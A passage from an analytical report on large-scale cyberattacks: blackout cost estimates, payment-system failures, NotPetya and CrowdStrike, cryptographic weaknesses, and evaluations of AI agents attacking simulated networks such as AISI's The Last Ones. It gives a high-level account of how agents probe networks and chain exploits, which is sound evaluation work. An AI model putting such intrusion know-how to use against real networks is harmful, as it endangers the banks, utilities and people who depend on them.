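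The Iberian blackout is weak evidence for a lower cost. Spain's main business federation put the cost to the country at €1.6 billion, or about $75 per person-day. The investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. The upper figure is hard to believe because it is close to everything Spain and Portugal produce in a day, and most people had power again well within a day. Incomes in both countries are also less than half the American level, so one would expect a lower cost there.

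Dragos and the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, provide a third check. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports their estimate that an attack which cut off 100,000 customers would do nearly $39 million of damage a day, or about $390 per customer. The United States has roughly two people per electricity customer, so this is a little under $200 per person per day. The American economy produces around $250 per person per day, so by GovAI's figures a blackout destroys somewhat more than half of normal output, which seems plausible for a modern economy without power.

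### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These checks all come from blackouts that lasted hours or a few days, and the daily cost changes as a blackout goes on. Some losses come at the start, such as ruined batches in factories and spoiled food in freezers, and businesses can make up part of the lost work later. Other losses begin only when reserves run out. Water tanks empty, and the backup generators at hospitals and telephone companies need fuel, which takes electricity to pump and deliver. The seventh day could therefore cost far more than the first, in which case fewer than 700 million person-days would add up to $100 billion.

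The size of the blackout also matters. After a storm, neighbouring states send repair crews and generators, but they can't spare them if they have lost power too. Comparing outages by total person-days is equally misleading when one affects fewer people for much longer. 700 million person-days is also 1.9 million people without power for a year, but most of them would move away long before the year was over.

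Timing may matter most. In February 2021 a winter storm disabled gas wells and power stations in Texas just as demand for heating peaked, and operators had to disconnect customers to save the grid. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, some for three days or longer. At $143 per person-day, the outages would have cost about $5 billion at most, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the losses from the storm at $80 billion to $130 billion, and the state counted 246 deaths. The cold would have done some of this damage anyway, but losing heat made burst pipes and deaths from cold more likely.

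An attacker can wait for extreme weather before striking the grid. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) compares a heatwave, a cyberattack, and a cyberattack during a heatwave, and traces the effects of each from the power network into the wider economy. Carnegie Mellon University researchers point out that most analyses of attacks assume a grid in normal operation, although weaknesses often appear only under stress.

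It is also unclear whether a blackout of this kind could threaten a society's survival, the most severe of the three levels of harm. Johansmeyer (2025) compares several blackouts, finds no significant civil unrest in them, and considers widespread unrest a remote prospect. However, police in New York arrested more than 3,000 people for looting during a 1977 blackout that lasted about a day. Past blackouts are also limited evidence, because nobody has observed 100 million people in a rich country without power for a week. CISA's *NIAC Catastrophic Power Outage Study*, written by a presidential advisory council, concerns an outage "beyond modern experience" in severity, scale and duration.

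### Damaging the equipment

Van der Merwe considers two ways to reach $100 billion. In one, the attackers physically damage critical equipment, and engineers cannot restore power until they repair or replace it. In the other, the attackers set off a cascading blackout and then keep the grid from recovering. He finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in either, and thinks the harder problem is coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

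Damaged equipment could make a blackout last. The largest transformers can be as big as a house, and manufacturers build them to order, which takes months or years. The United States has made slow progress towards stockpiling them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, in a 2021 law Congress told the Department of Energy to assess the options, but government auditors found in 2023 that the department had set no actionable objectives or time frames for the work.

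A power station's own machinery can also wreck it. In a 2009 accident caused partly by worn bolts, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia broke loose, flooding the plant and killing 75 people. The best-known evidence that hackers could do something similar is a 2007 US government test in which engineers destroyed a generator by remote command. But they had first turned off its protective equipment, and Dragos has questioned whether the method would work outside a controlled test. The attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 seem to have tried to damage equipment and failed.

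Even if every attempt succeeded, the attackers would need a great many. Suppose they destroyed a tenth of a region's generating capacity. Once engineers had restarted the grid, the remaining capacity could supply most customers most of the time, and operators could ration power by cutting off each district for a few hours a day. Rationing is costly and unpleasant but much less harmful than a week of darkness. To make rationing unworkable, the attackers would have to destroy most of the region's capacity, or enough transformers that the remaining power could not reach the cities.

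Russia's war on Ukraine gives some idea of the effort needed to black out a country. Power Magazine cites a count of 1,065 attacks on Ukrainian energy infrastructure up to the end of 2024, and World Bank estimates of more than $20 billion in damage. These were overwhelmingly missile, drone and artillery attacks, which don't depend on software flaws and can't be stopped by relays. Ukrainians have had long and frequent power cuts, but operators have kept most of the country supplied for at least part of the day. A cyberattack could in principle hit more sites at once than a missile campaign, but it would also have to do lasting damage at each site, and hackers have rarely done that even at a single site.

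### Triggering a cascade and keeping the grid down

A cascade seems to take far less effort because the grid's own protective devices do most of the disconnecting. The attacker only has to create an imbalance too large and too sudden for the reserves to absorb.

One way to cause such a blackout avoids power companies' networks. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021), a research review, discusses attackers who take over very large numbers of customers' devices, such as solar installations, and use them to disturb the grid's frequency. The review rates the technical difficulty as high because the attackers would have to control so many devices at once. It adds that criminals already run networks of hundreds of thousands or even millions of hacked machines. But most of those machines are computers and cameras that use little power, so the size of these networks is a poor guide to how much demand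 or supply an attacker could switch on or off.

Published simulations of such attacks disagree. Carnegie Mellon University researchers attribute this to many studies using made-up or outdated grid models that leave out the real grid's resilience, and to studies treating reserves and load shedding in incompatible ways. A cascade that starts easily in one of these models might not start on a grid that can lose any single component without failing. But most of the studies assume normal conditions, so they may miss the days when a real grid would be vulnerable.

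The shift to solar panels and batteries makes it harder to judge how difficult a blackout would be to cause. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that a dispersed grid is more resilient because an adversary has to disrupt vastly more targets to cause a blackout. That is true if the targets are independent, but one company often controls thousands of small installations remotely. The 2021 review warns that breaking into such a company may give attackers the same influence as breaking into all of its sites.

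Suppose the attackers succeed and 100 million people lose power. A cascade leaves most of the equipment intact because relays disconnect it to prevent damage. After the 2025 blackout, engineers restored a grid in that condition in 16 hours. A blackout of that length affecting 100 million people comes to about 67 million person-days and would cost just under $10 billion. To reach $100 billion, the attackers would have to delay the recovery for another six days.

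The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 also tried to delay the recovery, but staff restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Manual work would be slower on a highly automated grid with few people at its substations. Even so, once crews get to the equipment and disconnect it from the network, the attackers can no longer reach it. The attackers would also lose the advantage of surprise once the blackout began, because defenders would know they were under attack.

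If a few generators or transformers are damaged for reasons nobody understands, operators may hesitate to reconnect the others in case they lose those too. That hesitation might turn a one-day blackout into one lasting several days, with comparatively little destruction. In 2021, the owner of Colonial Pipeline shut down a working pipeline for five days because it didn't know how far the intruders had got. Grid operators are less likely to hold back for a full week across a whole region, because they would be weighing a possible risk to their machines against certain harm to millions of people, and a government would soon take part in the decision.

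### The Lloyd's scenario of 2015

A decade before GovAI's study, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated much larger losses from a similar blackout. In their report, *Business Blackout* (2015), malware damages generators in the north-eastern United States, the regional grid collapses, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. The attackers need to take only 50 of almost 700 generators offline, and the blackout lasts about four days, according to Fortune (2015). Insurance Journal reports a cost to the American economy of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, in which the attackers damage twice as many generators. Lloyd's described the attack as technologically possible but not necessarily likely, and used a benchmark of one such event in 200 years.

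Ninety-three million people without power for four days is about 370 million person-days, so Lloyd's estimate works out to roughly $650 per person-day, more than four times what GovAI's estimate implies. At $650 per person-day, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in about a day and a half.

Most of the difference comes from what Lloyd's counted. In the middle version of the scenario, half of the power returns within three days and 90% within three weeks, which is about as bad as everyone losing power for eight days. Direct losses to businesses and households come to about $130 billion, or $175 per person-day, fairly close to GovAI's rate. The total reaches $544 billion only because Lloyd's added the effects on the wider economy over the following five years. Those effects are real but the hardest to estimate, since no rich economy has gone through a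 blackout of that length. At $650 per person-day, the 2003 blackout would have cost more than $30 billion, at least three times what anyone estimated at the time.

The physical assumptions are more doubtful than the prices. The 50 generators make up about a tenth of the region's capacity. Grids keep reserves for lost generators, but rarely enough to cover so large a loss at once, and a total collapse would probably require a day of high demand and low reserves. The long recovery is even harder to explain, because the other nine-tenths of capacity would be undamaged and available once engineers had restarted the grid. Lloyd's, for good reasons, published only superficial details of the attack method, so outsiders cannot check whether 50 generators would be enough.

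The scenario still influenced policy debate. A 2017 memorandum from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cited it to show that attackers could fail at most of their targets and still cause a widespread blackout. According to the memorandum, utilities' security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. But it also described a successful attack as extremely difficult, requiring months of planning and a team with many kinds of expertise, and forecast that power would return within days in most places.

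### Why a $10 billion attack is easier

GovAI judges that grid attacks causing $10 billion of damage are "qualitatively easier" than those causing $100 billion. The smaller attacks may be easier because they need 70 million person-days without power, and the accidental blackouts of 2003 and 2025 reached roughly 50 million and 30 million. An attacker who set off a somewhat larger cascade than the one in 2003 would reach 70 million even if engineers restored power at their usual speed, and would not need to break heavy machinery or obstruct repairs for days.

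Actual attackers may aim for a smaller blackout. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading state prepares to knock out a large part of the American grid during a crisis, hoping to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without making retaliation certain. About one million customers lose power, and demand falls by three to five gigawatts, less than 1% of the American peak. At Dragos and Brattle's rate of $390 per customer per day, the blackout would have to last about five days to cost $2 billion. That is roughly ten million person-days without power, a seventieth of the total in GovAI's scenario.

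## Could an attack disable payments, or many services at once?

Banks and payment companies run on ordinary IT, so an attacker who wants to stop payments does not need to understand industrial equipment or cross from IT into OT, the step at which the Monterrey attacker failed. AI agents are also strongest in IT. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, that this is because each stage of a break-in produces error messages, logs or code that a model can read, so it gets immediate feedback on whether its last step worked. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 and that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

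Money in a bank account is an entry in a database, and restoring a database doesn't require a year's wait for parts, as replacing a power transformer can. An attacker could probably do more lasting harm than a day or two's outage would by altering the records, so that nobody knows who owns what, or by frightening people into emptying their accounts at banks that are working normally.

### How banks pay each other

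Large banks keep money, called reserves, in accounts at their country's central bank. In the United States, most large payments between banks go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. When a bank sends an instruction, Fedwire immediately moves the money from that bank's reserves to the recipient's. The payment is then final, so a bank that has paid the wrong party has to ask for its money back. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) reports that Fedwire handled about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, and that five banks sent nearly half of all payments. When a customer pays by card, however, their bank only promises to pay, and the banks settle the totals later in batches.

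Short payment outages do little harm. Fedwire closes for about two hours each evening and at weekends, so staff have regular time for repairs, and the Federal Reserve can keep it open late to clear a backlog. In February 2021 a maintenance error stopped it for several hours during a working day, but it was running again that afternoon.

A longer outage leaves some banks short of cash, because they have paid others without receiving the payments they expected. The central bank can lend them the difference. In November 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York left it paying for government bonds that it could not pass on to the buyers, and the Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. Governments can also close the banks temporarily to allow time for a response. President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week in March 1933, and depositors brought much of their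 money back when the banks reopened.

### When one large bank stops paying

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, call their study a "pre-mortem" because it examines a disaster that has not happened. They took the real Fedwire payments for each day of 2018 and removed those sent by one of the five most active banks. That bank still received money but paid none out, since Fedwire credits an account even if its owner's computers are down. They left the other banks' payments unchanged. They counted a bank as impaired if it ended the day with reserves more than two standard deviations below its own average for the previous 30 days.

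On average, 6% of banks fell below that line. They included some of the largest, and together held 38% of all bank assets outside the attacked bank. An attacker who somehow knew the worst day to strike could raise the effect by about 63%. A modelled attack on a company that provides services to several large and medium-sized banks impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average.

"Impaired" here means short of cash by a bank's own standards, which is much milder than failing. A bank whose reserves barely change from day to day counts as impaired after a small shortfall. The researchers used this threshold because they could not observe how much money each bank really needed. The missing money is still in the attacked bank's account, so the Federal Reserve could lend the other banks a similar sum until that bank can pay again. The total shortfall averages $122 billion on the first day and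 reaches $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve expanded its balance sheet by more than $1 trillion within a few weeks in March 2020, so it could probably cover the gap.

Lending helps less if banks withhold payments as a precaution. In a second version of the model, banks that notice missing payments begin to hold back their own. This barely changes the share of banks that are impaired, but the withheld payments come close to one day of US GDP. Most of those payments would eventually go through, but in the meantime some of the companies waiting for them would be unable to pay their suppliers or staff.

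### Corrupted records and frightened depositors

If attackers alter a bank's records of which customer owns which balance, a loan cannot restore them. Staff have to reconcile the records by comparing them with those of other banks, the central bank and customers, and settling every difference. In an early version of their paper, Eisenbach and colleagues called this "an unprecedented task", according to ProgramBusiness' *New York Fed Paper Warns a Cyberattack on Banks Could Cause Major* (2020).

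Backups help if they predate the damage. Many American banks store a protected copy of their customers' accounts outside their own networks every night, under an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. But a nightly copy also preserves any errors already in the records, and Eisenbach and colleagues cite figures showing that financial firms took more than half a year on average to notice a breach. An attacker who made changes slowly could therefore spoil months of backups. Doing this unnoticed on a large scale would be hard, because banks check their accounts against each other every day and customers complain when money goes missing. The false records would have to agree with one another, so the attacker would need to know how a bank's systems fit together. This is the nearest equivalent in finance to the plant-specific knowledge that an attack on OT requires.

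Unlike an ordinary outage, an attack that left nobody able to establish who owed what might turn missing payments into permanent losses. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the worst-hit 5% of banks would then each lose at least 37% of their core capital, which protects them from insolvency.

The paper also notes that a cyberattack partly prevents a bank run, since customers cannot withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down. They can still withdraw money they hold at other banks, and may do so if they think those banks will be attacked next. Rumours could be enough to prompt these withdrawals, so an attacker might cause a run on banks it had never broken into.

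### What a payments failure would cost

Lloyd's (2023) estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The estimate combines three levels of severity, the mildest of which would cost $2.2 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's and its partners at Cambridge gave the scenario a probability of about 3.3%, or one event in 30 years.

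Taken literally, these figures imply an average loss of nearly $120 billion a year from this one kind of attack. Nothing on record comes close. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund estimate of $2.5 billion for extreme losses from cyber incidents, over four times the 2017 level. The $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's scenario is 1,400 times larger. Like Lloyd's 2015 blackout scenario, it includes five years of effects on the wider economy. The loss is less than 1% of what the world produces in five years, so a small error in the assumed effect on growth would change it greatly.

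A rough calculation suggests more modest damage. The American economy produces about $85 billion a day. If, for illustration, a nationwide payments outage cost a tenth of that each day, the damage would reach $10 billion in a little over a day and $100 billion in about 12 days. A blackout stops most work immediately, whereas people who cannot pay today can often pay next week. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept trading with cheques that no bank could clear, and the economy held up well. But Irish shopkeepers knew their customers, and few people now carry a chequebook.

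Most countries have little to fall back on if digital payments fail. Tronco reports a survey of 25 central banks, published in December 2026, in which more than 70% said losing their country's largest payment provider for 24 hours would pose a critical or significant threat to the financial system. Ninety-two percent said offline digital payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms. Real attacks have been much smaller. In February, ransomware at the payment processor BridgePay left some American shops and local governments able to accept only cash.

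### What regulators have said since April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed financial regulators within days. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in April that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Business Today, 2026). The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. In August Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked financial institutions to make sure that they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* adds that he was especially worried about the few outside companies that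 the whole system depends on.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning in July and rated systemic cyber risk as "severe". The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes three scenarios. In the mildest, criminals steal from smaller institutions until customers move their money to larger banks. In the next, foreign intelligence services gain lasting access to the systems of large banks and financial authorities to spy on them. In the worst, a state uses a frontier model to disrupt payment and settlement systems simultaneously, spreads false information to worsen the panic, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in.

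The ESRB gives these scenarios no probabilities, and it assumes that the emergency arrangements fail in the worst one. The scenarios show what regulators worry about but are poor evidence of how likely it is. Still, the ESRB's reason for worrying is sound. The financial system has coped with cyberattacks because they have seldom succeeded and seldom overlapped, and cheap automated attacks could make both more common. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack chain would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models, although they do not suggest that every run would succeed.

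Regulators are less sure what to do. The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn* quotes Martin Moloney, a senior FSB official, as saying in December that it was "not obvious or clear" how to develop the tools regulators need. He doubted that making banks hold more capital was the right tool. Capital absorbs losses, but it cannot restart a payment system or restore a bank's records. In June the FSB also warned that rushed or badly executed security updates could add to the problem, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026).

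### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Banks, hospitals, airlines and utilities use much of the same software, so one fault can reach all of them. Two incidents give an idea of the possible scale.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The program, NotPetya, spread by itself through each network and scrambled computers' disks beyond recovery. In Ukraine it disrupted banks, cash machines, transport and government offices. It also reached foreign companies with Ukrainian operations and spread through their networks worldwide within hours. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

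The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and handled much of its cargo by hand in the meantime. The attack cost it $250 million to $300 million in all. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, Maersk recovered one crucial set of records only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the server that held the last intact copy. The worm had reached the company's many other copies, which were all online.

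The second incident, on 19 July 2024, was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that made about 8.5 million Windows computers crash whenever they started. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call lines failed. In finance, the outage locked payroll companies' clients out of their systems and delayed some employees' pay, according to Tronco. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them one at a time. About 97% were working again six days later. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

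Shared software has therefore already caused damage at or near the $10 billion level, once through an attack and once through a mistake. If damage rose in proportion to the number of computers disabled, an event causing about $100 billion in damage would have to disable about 20 times as many computers as the CrowdStrike update, or some 170 million. The number needed could be higher, because CrowdStrike's customers include many large companies whose computers matter more than most. It could also be lower, because an attacker would probably destroy the data on each computer, which the CrowdStrike update left intact.

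### Could one flaw replace hundreds of intrusions?

GovAI sees coordination as the main obstacle to a $100 billion grid attack. A flaw in software that all the targets use might make coordination easier. Exploiting the flaw could replace the first step of the attack chain at every target at once, and a self-spreading program could replace the second.

An attacker who gains access to many networks can't necessarily exploit them all. In 2020 Russian spies slipped malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The spies then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. They had reason to be selective, since each further break-in risked exposing them and took skilled people time. AI agents could do much of that work, on thousands of networks in parallel, which may be AI's most important contribution to such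 an attack.

NotPetya did not have to be tailored to each victim, because wiping a computer requires no knowledge of what the computer is for. This approach works well against services that consist of IT, but much less well against OT. A program that erased office computers at 200 power companies would not open any breakers, though some owners might shut down operations as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did. To damage machinery at all 200, the attacker would still need to understand each site or find sites that were nearly identical.

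Even in IT, a common flaw affects only the systems that contain it. The ESRB notes that the effect depends on a supplier's market share. Microsoft said that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, and Macs were unaffected. Large banks may also run different versions of a program or keep their most important systems on separate networks. Attackers can use a flaw in popular software only until it is fixed. Once an attack begins, defenders are all looking for the same cause and can apply the same fix, as happened with CrowdStrike.

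Cloud computing concentrates the risk further, because many firms rent computers from the same few companies. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted banks, payment apps and government services in several countries for about 15 hours. But Amazon's engineers could repair the fault centrally, which is much quicker than sending technicians to millions of machines. An attacker who wanted a longer outage would have to keep those engineers out or destroy both customers' data and their backups.

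A shared flaw also weakens the argument Kevin Mandia made to Axios that attackers would save their best weapons for a few targets. If one weapon works on every system with the flaw but will stop working soon after its first use, attackers may do better to use it widely.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The mathematics of cryptography is one of the most widely shared components. Banks use encryption to keep messages secret, and digital signatures to prove who sent an instruction and that nobody has changed it. As PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* (2026) explains, online banking logins, card payments and digitally signed contracts all rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems would take any computer too long to solve.

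On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

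A flaw that made digital signatures practical to forge would come closest to replacing hundreds of separate intrusions. An attacker might be able to impersonate banks to one another, or pass off malicious software as a genuine update. The flaw could not be fixed quickly, because every affected system would have to switch to signatures based on different mathematics. But an attack based on a real weakness can still be far too slow to carry out. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two cryptographic methods, and neither affected any system in use. Large payment networks also have other protections, such as private connections and limits on who can send instructions.

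Thieves have so far found it easier to steal access to payment systems than to break the cryptography that protects them. In 2016, hackers broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and used it to send fraudulent payment messages, taking more than $100 million from the bank's account in New York.

The remedy is to adopt the new standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives the most important services until 2031 and everything else until 2035. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Its regulatory arm asked banks and insurers for contingency plans.

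The announcements unsettled investors before anyone had reported an attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official felt the need to say that "bank accounts are not being drained". The plunge is weak evidence of how bank customers would behave, because cryptocurrency owners have no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to them.

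## How well can AI agents break into networks?

An attacker who wants to stop a bank or a power company usually has to start by getting into an ordinary office network and moving around in it, which are the first two steps of the attack chain. Past attacks are poor evidence of how reliably AI agents can do this, because investigators see only the intrusions that somebody notices. Researchers learn more from a cyber range, a simulated network built to test attackers or defenders, because they can repeat the same attack many times and record the failures too.

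### How an agent finds a way in

In a typical test, the agent gets a goal, a computer connected to the target network and a set of standard security tools. It begins by listing the machines it can reach and working out what software they run. Then it guesses at a weakness, such as a reused password, an account with more permissions than it needs, or a flaw in a program. It tests the guess and reads the response. An error message might rule out the guess or suggest a better one, and the agent tries again.

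In a successful test, the agent usually reaches its goal in steps. It gains something small, such as a password or control of one more machine, which lets it see parts of the network that were hidden before, and then it searches again from there. It also has to keep track of what it has learned, because a name it found on one machine may turn out hours later to be a login for another.

Breaking in through a software flaw takes more work than logging in with a reused password. The agent first has to find a flaw, by reading the program's code or giving the program unusual input. It then has to develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The flaw may only crash the program until the agent finds a way to use the crash to take control of it. Well-protected programs have several layers of defence, so the agent often needs to combine several flaws.

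More computing helps with all of this because failed attempts do little harm and success is easy to recognise. An agent guessing passwords, for example, can tell whether each one works, so it can be wrong nearly every time and still succeed. The people running it can let it work for longer, restart it, or divide the search among many copies. They measure the work in tokens, the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long runs the harness condenses the earlier work into a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens that depend on such summaries.

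### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an AI agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI planted a 32-step route to the database.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

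| Model | Date | Tokens per run | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The study found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, about 400 times the largest budget AISI used. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all 32 with 100 million. Anyone can buy more computing without knowing anything about hacking, as the study points out, but on this range a better model helped far more.

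The number of steps makes the earlier models look closer to finishing than they were. The best run in the study reached step 22, more than two-thirds of the way by count. But the researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish, so the later steps are longer. (AISI has since put the whole task at 20 hours.)

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the press report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. Doubling the completion rate may have taken only a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 3 runs in 10, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 6 in 10. The real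 steps differ in difficulty, but the same effect probably explains why a long chain can go uncompleted for years before two or three models complete it in quick succession.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders and little defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

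*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a harder set of tests from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. Some of the networks had antivirus software or honeypots (decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them). The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking in through a website and 31.7% of those that involved spreading through a network from a first foothold. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so its success there did not reliably indicate how it would do on other tests.

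Hints raised the two success rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. For the websites, the hints included which pages had flaws. GPT-5.5 therefore had trouble finding weaknesses, but it also failed to exploit most of those the researchers pointed out. The agents missed hidden parts of websites, did well in one run and badly in the next, and set off honeypots. But they also found real flaws that the researchers had not known about in popular software.

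### How fast agents are improving

AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks using a model's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the first rate would turn a one-hour horizon into nearly three hours, and the second into nearly six.

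Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend, and two models are too few to tell.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate by testing models and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. Because this agrees with AISI's findings, the speed-up is unlikely to be an accident of one set of tasks.

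Both estimates probably understate what agents can do with a realistic token budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task and required 80% reliability. An attacker who can try again would accept much lower reliability. On the other hand, these tasks test one skill at a time, and an agent that is good at each skill may still be unable to combine them over a long attack.

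The best models are available only from companies that can refuse or monitor dangerous requests, so attackers may have to rely on open-weight models. AISI found that a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. At AISI's February rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months is about one doubling.

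### Was Mythos a leap?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, some people suspected that its cyber capabilities were exaggerated. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding flaws from developing exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic had described together.

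For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the margin of error is wide (3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch also found two reasons why some sceptics had seen no difference between the models. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two.

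The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. After Anthropic gave many companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and four of its other reports were false alarms.

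Curl is a demanding test because other tools had already removed the easier flaws. Mythos Preview could find more flaws elsewhere than it did in curl, especially in the old, seldom updated software that runs many industrial sites. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

Epoch concluded that the clearest gains in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These gains come partly from progress on exploits, because an agent can prove that a suspected flaw is real by exploiting it. This also spares attackers much of the work of checking results, which the people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 had to do.

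### Zero Energy

The Last Ones could not show whether agents would succeed against a network that someone had tried to secure. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many of the recommended practices for defending a network, and AISI did not deliberately include a route for attackers.

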